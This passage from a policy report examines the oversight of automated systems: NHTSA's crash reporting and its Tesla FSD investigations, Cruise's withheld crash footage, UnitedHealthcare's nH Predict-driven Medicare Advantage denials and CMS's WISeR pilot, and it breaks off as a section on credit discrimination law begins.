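The agency amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), gives companies five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is hit. For systems at Level 3 and above, companies must also report crashes after which a vehicle has to be towed, and must report many lesser crashes monthly. Makers of Level 2 systems no longer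 have to report a crash just because a car needed towing. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May notice, NHTSA expects roughly 110 companies to report about 3,700 Level 2 crashes and 5,400 crashes of more automated vehicles a year under the order.

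In December 2024, news outlets reported that advisers to President-elect Donald Trump wanted to abolish the order, which Tesla disliked. The 2025 amendment made reporting easier for Tesla and its competitors, but NHTSA kept the order and now plans to turn it into a regulation. It has also opened several new investigations of Tesla since the amendment. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the easier rules alone would not show capture.

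### From a report to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for patterns in crash reports, owners' complaints and news stories. If it finds one, it opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the manufacturer for records. It can then upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, which involves more technical testing and comparisons with other manufacturers' cars. This stage typically takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The agency then closes the case or presses for a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order a recall after a hearing, and the manufacturer can fight the order in court.

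Members of the public can also petition for an investigation. On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition with three links to videos of Tesla robotaxis allegedly speeding through school zones. It opened a review 16 days later to decide whether to grant the petition, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

In court, the government has to prove that a defect exists. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that this requires a significant number of failures. What counts as significant depends partly on the failure rate and the part's importance to safety. Most manufacturers settle long before a case reaches court, but both sides negotiate knowing what the agency would have to prove.

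Some investigations end without a recall. In February 2022, after hundreds of owners had complained that their Teslas braked for no reason, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation that eventually covered 695,000 cars. It closed that evaluation more than four years later, on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

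### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

In mid-2021 Tesla began to remove radar from its cars and rely on cameras alone. Sun glare, fog or dust can obscure a camera's view, so Tesla also introduced software meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, into whether FSD can handle poor visibility. Four reports under the Standing General Order prompted the evaluation, including one about a Tesla that had killed a pedestrian.

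NHTSA had identified nine crashes when it closed this stage on 18 March 2026. According to its closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it learned of seven from the order or media reports, two from the manufacturer and none from drivers' complaints. The document also lists seven report numbers, so the agency probably learned of all seven crashes through the order. The braking case, by contrast, started with complaints. Drivers notice when a car brakes for no reason, but they may not know that a warning should have appeared and didn't.

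In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either failed to detect ordinary conditions that were blinding the cameras or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes like these, in which FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an improved warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The timing suggests that the duty to report prompted the work, though Tesla may have had other reasons. Tesla's analysis was that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) said the three crashes would not have occurred, a stronger claim than the one in NHTSA's document. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

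### Where 841 days went

The dates in the closing document are precise enough to calculate most of the enforcement lag.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash, 28 November 2023 | Tesla's report, 27 June 2024 | 212 |
| Tesla's report | Preliminary evaluation opens, 17 October 2024 | 112 |
| Preliminary evaluation opens | Engineering analysis opens, 18 March 2026 | 517 |
| **Total** | | **841** |

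The 212-day delay occurred at the second of the five steps, in which the record reaches the regulator. At the time, a company had one day to report a death after receiving notice of the crash. It is unclear whether Tesla took nearly seven months to learn about the crash or reported it late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into reports that Tesla had filed months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. If the company had known about the fatal crash all along, the maximum fine for one report 212 days late would be about $5.9 million at current rates.

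It seems reasonable that the agency took another 112 days to act. A single crash in bright sun might have many causes, and the agency had four reports by the time it acted.

The preliminary evaluation took 61 per cent of the total time. Some of that was spent waiting for Tesla, since NHTSA (2024) sent its questions on 5 November 2024 and extended the deadline for one of them to 31 January 2025. But another 411 days passed between that date and the upgrade, so unless the agency later granted much more time, most of the delay came from its own work on the answers. Tesla kept selling the cars during this period. The investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles at the end of the preliminary evaluation, and 3.2 million once the second stage added the newer model years.

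### What Tesla could not count

Nine crashes is probably too low a figure. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. Mandatory reporting depends on a company's ability to find its own crashes, and Tesla collects more data from its cars than most manufacturers do. When NHTSA opened engineering analysis EA26002, in a second document with the same title, it added six more recent incidents that may be related.

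On 2 July 2026, the day it closed the braking case, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed questions about FSD. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. It also asked why Tesla had changed a warning about degraded vision from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Other questions were about 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including one that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Tesla must also state whether it intends to recall the cars and, if not, why.

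The answers were due on 12 August. A week earlier, Tesla asked for more time on eight questions, and the agency agreed the next day to wait until 23 September, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The investigation still appears to be open in December 2026, with no recall announced. By 5 December, 1,103 days had passed since the fatal crash. If the engineering analysis takes the usual 18 months, it will end in September 2027.

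A parallel investigation of FSD has also been slow. Electrek (2026) reported that NHTSA opened it on 7 October 2025 after linking 58 incidents to traffic violations such as running red lights. Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but the agency had granted a fourth extension by 20 March (NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026)). According to CBT News, Tesla said that answering several federal investigations at once increased the risk of incomplete replies. That may be true, but it also means a company with more suspected defects can take longer to answer questions about each one.

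### The Autopilot recall

An earlier investigation did end in a recall. In August 2021 NHTSA began to examine why Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting parked emergency vehicles. It upgraded the case in June 2022 to examine whether Autopilot might add to risk "by undermining the effectiveness of the driver's supervision", as quoted by Klender. Investigators had found signs that drivers in some crashes were doing what Autopilot required of them, so the requirements themselves could be at fault.

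In December 2023, 28 months after the investigation opened, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. It did not agree with the agency's analysis, but it sent out a software update with more prominent alerts and stricter checks on whether drivers were paying attention.

In April 2024, NHTSA closed the original case and opened a new one to find out whether Tesla's update worked, because updated cars had kept crashing. Part of the remedy also required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. In a letter the next month, the agency cited 20 crashes of updated cars. It asked Tesla about the change from a double to a single pull of the stalk to turn on Autopilot, and how many employees worked on the human side of the design, according to The Verge Today's *Tesla autopilot nhtsa recall crash data request*.

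Twenty crashes do not prove that the update failed, since it could have prevented many others. Judging whether it worked requires knowing how often cars crashed per mile before and after the update. A recall still counts as the end of the enforcement lag, whether or not the cars have become safer.

### Crashes without miles

Tesla reported 236 crashes with driver assistance engaged in July 2026, a record, and four of them were fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). The Standing General Order does not require data on miles driven, so the mileages in this example are invented. If Tesla's customers drove 300 million miles with the software on that month, there was one reported crash for every 1.3 million miles. If they drove a billion miles, there was one for every 4.2 million.

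Comparing manufacturers is even harder. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company whose cars automatically send it crash data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to call. Tesla's count is high partly because it receives more data from its cars.

Tesla offers its own statistics on the safety of FSD. Its finance chief reportedly said that a car using FSD was ten times safer than one with a human driver, and Musk has used a chart to claim 85 per cent fewer crashes. On 16 June 2026, two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, challenged these figures in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They based the letter largely on a Reuters investigation.

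The senators' most damaging point is that Tesla counted its own cars' crashes that set off an airbag, but compared them with federal figures for crashes after which a vehicle was towed, a broader category. If ordinary cars had one airbag crash and two tow-away crashes per million miles, a Tesla fleet with one airbag crash per million miles would be as safe as other cars but look twice as safe. They also objected that Tesla compared its fairly new cars with the much older national fleet and relied on automatic data transmission, which can fail in a severe crash. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that damage and poor connectivity can affect the data it captures.

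The senators also criticised Tesla for counting a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, when NHTSA's window is 30 seconds. This objection is less clear-cut, because a five-second window may miss crashes in which the driver took over in an emergency that FSD had created, while a 30-second window will include some that the driver alone caused. The longer window is better for finding possible defects, but neither gives an accurate crash rate for FSD.

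Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, fleet size, road type and driving conditions. NHTSA had rejected a similar proposal in May. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism rather than a way to compare technologies, and said that adding mileage would change the order's focus and increase the burden on companies. NHTSA can still request mileage during an investigation, and in July it asked Tesla for monthly totals since July 2024 for FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. The mileage question was not among the eight with a later deadline.

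So NHTSA may now be able to calculate the crash rate it needs for the FSD case. But it gets the mileage only after it has decided to investigate, and a crash rate would have helped it decide sooner. Reporting mileage before an investigation would be a real burden for manufacturers whose cars do not record when the software is on, but a small one for Tesla, which advertises crash rates per mile. In comments summarised in the Federal Register, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, asked instead that companies explain how and where they will publish crash and exposure data.

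NHTSA's crash-reporting order also leaves out near misses, because a close call with no impact does not count as a crash. Former Tesla workers who labelled video from the cars told Reuters that they had seen vehicles nearly hit children. NHTSA declined to add such events to the order because of the extra burden.

### What the public cannot read

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the software was designed for, and the written account of what happened. Everything else is public apart from personal information, so the senators overstated the case when they asked why the agency lets Tesla "redact all details". But without those three items, an outsider often can't tell whether Autopilot or FSD was on, or what it did.

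In October 2026, for example, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported on a Tesla that had crossed a highway median in New Jersey and killed a man. Tesla had confirmed to the agency that driver assistance was on, but the details were redacted. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on three other deaths for which the details were also redacted.

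Markey and Blumenthal said Tesla is the only company that regularly makes such redactions. Tesla has argued in court that the details would help competitors judge how well each version of its software performs. NHTSA says federal law bars it from releasing confidential business information, and that it will keep reviewing what companies have withheld to see whether it can publish more. The agency sees the full reports and can still find defects, but the redactions prevent journalists and outside researchers, such as those who exposed the problem with the Epic sepsis model, from checking whether it has overlooked any.

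### Cruise and the missing footage

In California, driverless cars need a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to use the roads and another from its Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. In 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had both permits and ran robotaxis in San Francisco. That August, after a collision with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

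On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misinterpreted the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the employees showed only the footage up to the first stop, and officials learned about the dragging from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

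Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired reported in January 2024 that employees had intended to show all of it, but that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm found no proof that Cruise had planned to deceive regulators, but it blamed poor leadership and hostility towards them.

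Cruise had also omitted the dragging from reports it sent to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. In September 2024 it agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million. That November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. California's Public Utilities Commission imposed a further penalty of $112,500. These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits was more serious. Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

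### A permit and a defect

The DMV took 22 days to take Cruise's cars off the road, while NHTSA took 841 days to reach the second stage of its FSD investigation. The gap is partly due to differences between the cases. Cruise had fewer than a thousand cars, and cameras had recorded exactly what one of them did. FSD is in millions of private cars, and investigators can establish its suspected fault, a warning that comes too late, only by comparing many crashes.

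The rest of the difference comes from the law. The DMV could suspend a permit because it no longer trusted the company, without showing how often the software failed. NHTSA has to gather evidence that a defect exists, largely from records the manufacturer holds. A company in Tesla's position loses little by answering slowly, since its cars stay on the road while the agency waits, whereas a company with a suspended permit has a strong reason to answer quickly. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars in November 2023, about five weeks after the crash, so the federal recall process can also be fast when the company wants to get back on the road.

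A regulator that licenses a company cannot always act against it quickly. In July 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and threatened its licences to make and sell cars in the state. A judge did not rule against Tesla until December 2025, and the DMV then gave the company time to correct its marketing. That case required a hearing before any penalty, whereas the rules for driverless cars let the DMV suspend a company before hearing from it. Whether a regulator can act before a hearing probably matters more than whether it issues a licence.

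Suspending first also makes a regulator's mistakes more harmful. If a fleet of robotaxis is safer than the human drivers it replaces, suspending it over one crash will lead to more injuries, and nobody will know who the victims are, as with delayed medicines. The DMV had better grounds than a single crash because it believed Cruise had withheld evidence, and a regulator that depends on a company's records cannot judge the company's safety once it has reason to doubt them.

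The federal government may narrow the states' role. NHTSA describes replacing an "onerous patchwork" of state laws as a key principle of its automated vehicle policy, though it said this about duplicate crash reports, not permits. If Congress abolished state permits without giving NHTSA a similar power, officials who discovered another incomplete video would have to start with a preliminary evaluation.

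## Coverage predictions in Medicare Advantage

When an insurer stops paying for an older patient's stay in a nursing facility, the patient gets a letter and can appeal, go home or pay the bill. No one files an incident report, as they would after a car crash.

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, has two forms. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for the care they provide. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers a fixed monthly sum for each person they enrol, however much care that person uses, as the Medicare Rights Center explains, so an insurer keeps more of the money if it spends less on care. More than half of all beneficiaries are now in Medicare Advantage. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, runs traditional Medicare and regulates the private plans.

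Medicare Advantage plans must cover nearly everything that traditional Medicare covers. Traditional Medicare mostly checks claims after treatment, while the private plans often require doctors to get approval first, which is called prior authorisation. Prior authorisation can spare patients useless treatment, but it also lets the insurer refuse expensive treatment.

Many of the disputed refusals concern post-acute care, which patients may need when they leave hospital after a stroke or a fall. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 in 2023 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which offers nursing and therapy. It paid an average of $24,000 for a stay in a rehabilitation facility, which offers more intensive therapy, and $43,000 for a stay in a long-term acute care hospital,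 which takes the sickest patients. A month of nursing and therapy visits at home cost it about $1,900 in 2022, so insurers can save a great deal by sending patients home.

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

nH Predict is a program from naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care for several insurers. It estimates how many days of care a patient will need from the experience of similar patients. Suppose five similar patients had needed 10, 14, 16, 20 and 23 days. Their average is 16.6 days, but two of the five needed longer. The real calculation is presumably more elaborate, but any such estimate will be too short for some patients, so it matters whether the insurer treats it as a forecast or as a limit.

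*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility on 3 June 2019. A naviHealth document appears to show a predicted stay of 16.6 days, and the patient's lawyer said naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day, though a single match could be a coincidence.

UnitedHealth Group, the parent company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in May 2020. The next year, UnitedHealthcare began moving its Medicare Advantage patients' post-acute care to naviHealth. Notes in a January 2022 presentation describe a naviHealth coordinator using nH Predict, while the patient was still in hospital, "to determine optimal" placement after discharge. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the notes were wrong if they implied that the program decided admissions, and that only human reviewers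 could issue a final denial.

It is well established that naviHealth's staff used the predictions and that naviHealth refused care, but whether the predictions determined the refusals is still in dispute. The health news site STAT reported that managers set employees performance goals that required them to follow the algorithm's recommendations closely. If that is right, UnitedHealthcare's statement could be true and still mean little, because a reviewer under such a target can personally sign every denial while following the algorithm every time.

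### Who found the problem

Patients and their families were the first to encounter the problem, when they appealed individual refusals. An appeal decides whether one person needs more care, so it is a poor way to discover that many refusals have a common cause. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT publicly linked the refusals to a common cause in March 2023, in their investigation *Denied by AI*. The Senate subcommittee held a hearing and opened its inquiry on 17 May.

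In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth Group and naviHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. Payerchin (2023), in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, reported that the case could cover thousands of people in 21 states. The subcommittee's majority staff published their report in October 2024, after reading more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It included figures that CMS had never collected. These are UnitedHealthcare's initial denials as a share of requests:

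| Type of request | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Rehabilitation facility | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

For skilled nursing, that is a rise from about 3,000 denials in 2019 to about 34,000 in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests. Other figures in the report make it harder to attribute the rise to naviHealth, despite the timing. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing had already tripled in 2020, before it gave naviHealth the work. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, and its denial rate for skilled nursing fell from 7.1 per cent in 2019 to 6.3 per cent in 2022. CVS had a higher rate than UnitedHealthcare in all four years. The program may well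 have contributed to UnitedHealthcare's denials, but a decision by managers to be stricter would produce the same figures. The subcommittee's staff said the data were troubling whether software or human judgement caused the denials.

They had better evidence about a different program, which sorted requests into those UnitedHealthcare could approve automatically and those its staff had to review. According to minutes from April 2021, the program made reviews faster and increased denials in tests. The company said denials rose because the program helped reviewers find contrary evidence they had previously missed. The explanation and the extra denials may both have been correct, but the minutes do not describe any independent check. A committee tentatively approved the program in May 2021.

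The table also leaves out the decision for which nH Predict is best known, which is when to stop paying for a patient already admitted. The table counts refusals to admit a patient, while the 16.6-day prediction concerned this later decision. In July 2026, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare asking for yearly counts of the notices that end such stays and of patients who received another notice after winning an appeal.

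### What the overseers already knew

CMS knew that insurers were wrongly refusing care before STAT reported it. In its 2015 audits, CMS had cited 56 per cent of the insurer contracts it examined for clinically inappropriate denials. The inspector general of its parent department, Health and Human Services, published that figure in 2018 and recommended that CMS pay more attention to appeals, which it had still not done in 2022.

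That year the inspector general reported on a sample of requests that insurers had denied in 2019. Reviewers concluded that 13 per cent of the denied requests for prior authorisation met Medicare's rules, which would mean about 85,000 wrongful denials over the whole year. The inspector general identified post-acute care as one of the areas where such errors were most likely, and noted that insurers had a financial incentive to deny care. So a year before STAT's first article, the government knew roughly how often insurers were wrong and in what kinds of care, though neither finding concerned an algorithm.

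CMS could not have seen the rise at UnitedHealthcare in its routine data, because it required only totals for all kinds of care. The company's overall denial rate barely moved, from 7.3 per cent in 2019 to 7.6 per cent in 2022. If post-acute care made up 2 per cent of its requests (an invented share), the 14-point rise there would have added

0.02 × 14 = 0.28 percentage points

to the overall rate. Denials of post-acute care could more than double without any visible change in the figure CMS received. Commenters had asked CMS to collect data by type of service, but it replied that so much information could be overwhelming. In August 2024 it proposed to collect the data after all. A pilot began in 2026, and CMS expects to require the data from 2027, but KFF warns that they will not be available for several years.

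### What appeals reveal

The best evidence on wrongful denials comes from appeals. Insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024 and denied 7.7 per cent of requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those appealed.

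The HHS inspector general obtained more detailed figures from 19 insurers for June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing, and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers the two more expensive kinds of care.

| Type of request | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
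|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |

It is tempting to conclude that 95 per cent of the skilled nursing denials were wrong. But suppose insurers issue 1,000 of them. Patients appeal 180 and win 171, and nobody tests the other 820. If *u* is the share of those 820 that were wrong, and every successful appeal corrected a real error, the error rate among all denials is

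(171 + 820*u*) / 1,000

If all the patients who gave up had weak cases, *u* is 0 and the error rate is 17 per cent. If they all had good cases and were too ill or confused to fight, *u* is 1 and the rate is 99 per cent. If *u* is 13 per cent, as the inspector general found in the earlier sample covering many kinds of care, the rate would be about 28 per cent. Appeal figures alone can't narrow this range, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Doctors would have to re-examine a random selection of denials, including those that nobody appealed.

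The same problem affects the "90 per cent error rate" attributed to UnitedHealth's AI. The claim was circulating again on social media in September 2026 (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). The figure comes from the 2023 lawsuit, which based it on denials reversed on appeal.

Even 17 per cent is not a firm minimum, because an insurer may reverse a denial that was correct. KFF points out that when an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and the plan's published quality rating suffers if the reviewer overturns the denial. An insurer that expects few appeals might find it easier to concede them all. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 per cent of appealed denials for skilled nursing. Either nearly all of those denials were wrong or the company rarely defends a denial on appeal, and in both cases patients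 who don't appeal are at a disadvantage.

Insurers can make money this way even if they lose nearly every appeal. Of the 1,000 denials in the example, 829 stand. Those stays would have cost about $13 million at traditional Medicare's average payment. The insurer saves that amount minus the cost of any cheaper care it pays for instead. Patients who win their appeals still get care later, since an initial denial delayed post-acute care by five or six days on average.

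NaviHealth handled half of the skilled nursing requests in the inspector general's review. It denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9 per cent for other contractors. These gaps are fairly small and might partly reflect different patients. Denial rates varied far more between insurers, from 0.4 to 23 per cent. Appeals against NaviHealth's denials succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

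Blumenthal and Hawley argued in their letter that the disparities had persisted or grown worse since 2022. This is only partly right for UnitedHealthcare. Its denial rate for skilled nursing was 12.9 per cent in June 2024, slightly above the 2022 figure, but its rates had fallen to 66 per cent for rehabilitation and 71 per cent for long-term hospitals, according to MedCity News. Both of those rates remained well above the averages for smaller insurers.

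AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the inspector general had ignored wide differences in the cost and quality of post-acute care, as Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings* reported. Several studies, mostly using data from before 2019, give this view some support. They found that Medicare Advantage patients get less post-acute care than others and do as well or better. Some denials probably save patients from a pointless stay. That could help justify a high denial rate, but it does less to explain why 95 per cent of the denials that patients appeal are reversed.

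Appeals will also become less informative if insurers learn to predict them. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal. Its stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. But an insurer could use such a model to approve requests from patients who would appeal and keep refusing the rest, which would lower its reversal rate without helping patients who never appeal. The emails do not show that UnitedHealthcare built the model, and its 99.7 per cent reversal rate 18 months later suggests that it had not eliminated many of the denials that would be overturned on appeal.

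### What CMS requires and what its auditors can see

CMS tightened its rules in April 2023, a month after STAT's first article, although it had begun work on them earlier. Since January 2024, an insurer may refuse a particular kind of post-acute care only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for it. The insurer may apply its own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete. CMS said in a February 2024 memo that an AI program may "assist" in predicting how long a patient will stay, but the decision to end coverage must be based on that patient's own circumstances. So an insurer can't stop paying on the 17th day merely because the program predicted 16.6 days.

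The Senate subcommittee complained that CMS had not told insurers how to keep the prediction from influencing the person who decides on coverage. The subcommittee recommended that each insurer's internal committee on prior authorisation write rules to prevent this, and that insurers disclose how they use predictive software.

CMS audits insurers every year. For 2024 it added narrower audits of compliance with the new coverage rules and planned to examine insurers that served about 88 per cent of enrollees. Its auditors include doctors who read a selection of denied requests and judge whether each patient met the coverage criteria. These reviews can catch plainly wrongful denials. But the criteria are often vague, such as whether an illness is "complex enough" for hospital care, so a doctor who reads denials one at a time may find many doubtful ones defensible.

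A file of this kind need not show what a program predicted or whether the reviewer felt bound by it. Commenters on a separate CMS rule asked that insurers report the software and the people involved in each decision. CMS answered that the value to doctors would not justify the extra work for insurers. An auditor who had the predictions could compare them with the dates on which coverage actually ended. Those dates should be scattered around the predictions if reviewers were judging each patient individually, and bunched just after them if reviewers were following the program. This pattern appears only across many patients, as does miscalibration in medical software, which the FDA's incident database cannot detect.

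The inspector general recommended in June 2026 that CMS collect data on each request, including the type of care and the contractor that handled it, and find out why insurers reverse so many skilled nursing denials. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations. Its report on the data collection is due on 7 December. The data would show which contractors refuse the most care, but not what their software predicted.

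### The lawsuit and the states

The Minnesota lawsuit has come closer to examining the algorithm than CMS's published audit plans do, and lawsuits have also brought out company records on hiring software. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the contract claims proceed (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that UnitedHealthcare's plan documents said clinicians would make coverage decisions. The families argue that the company broke this promise by leaving decisions to nH Predict, and this claim gave them grounds to demand evidence of how the company used the program.

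On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over some or all of the documents the families had requested in six of seven categories (Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The case is still at an early stage three years after it was filed. In May the court moved the families' deadline for expert evidence on whether they can sue on behalf of all affected patients to 14 September (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026)). UnitedHealth then asked to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would undo prices a regulator has accepted. The families replied in August that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026)). No court has ruled on whether nH Predict made the coverage decisions.

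States have written more explicit rules. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. But federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, apart from licensing and solvency rules, so laws like California's mainly protect people with other kinds of insurance. These laws also have the same weakness as UnitedHealthcare's assurance, because a human can make the final decision and still defer to the program.

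### CMS tries AI-assisted authorisation itself

On 1 January 2026 CMS began a trial of a similar system in traditional Medicare. The trial, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), requires prior authorisation for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS hired six technology companies to review the requests and invited them to use AI, which makes it a deployer, in this report's terms, as well as a regulator. Each company runs its own proprietary algorithm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*.

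The companies can earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim (Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, November). CMS added two safeguards. A clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The second safeguard is weak if few patients appeal. If patients appealed and won at the same rates as in Medicare Advantage, where 11.5 per cent of denials are appealed and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeed, a company would lose its payment for about 9 per cent of its denials.

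Doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS in March for its records. The first 1,000 or so pages showed widespread delays and denials and included reports of harm to patients, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). The group opposes this use of automated decisions, but the records come from the government. The reports of harm do not prove that delays caused it.

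In October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) described a second batch of records, in which CMS looks more alert. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned, and demanded corrections. It noticed these problems within weeks, whereas UnitedHealthcare's denials rose for years without the increase appearing in the agency's data. CMS could demand records and replies directly from the companies because it was their customer.

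But the public learned of the letters about seven months later, and only because of a lawsuit. CMS also has an interest in the trial's success, since it chose the companies and wants the savings. Outside pressure has come mainly from Congress. Four Democratic senators asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the trial's legal status. It concluded on 12 May that WISeR counts as a rule, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Congress can therefore repeal it by a fast-track vote, and Democrats have introduced resolutions to do so.

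## AI in lending

A rejected borrower has only the lender's letter to go on, whereas a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for care often has a doctor who thinks the refusal is wrong. The letter won't show whether the lender's model treats women or Black applicants worse than others. Detecting this kind of discrimination requires comparing many applicants, using files that the lender holds.

The main federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, forbids lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status and, since 1976, by race, colour, religion, national origin, age and a few other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been responsible for the detailed rules, called Regulation B, since 2011. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is the deliberate use of a forbidden characteristic, such as a policy of giving women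 lower credit limits. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. A lender whose model never receives an applicant's race is unlikely to commit disparate treatment by race but may well cause a disparate impact.

### What a rejected applicant learns

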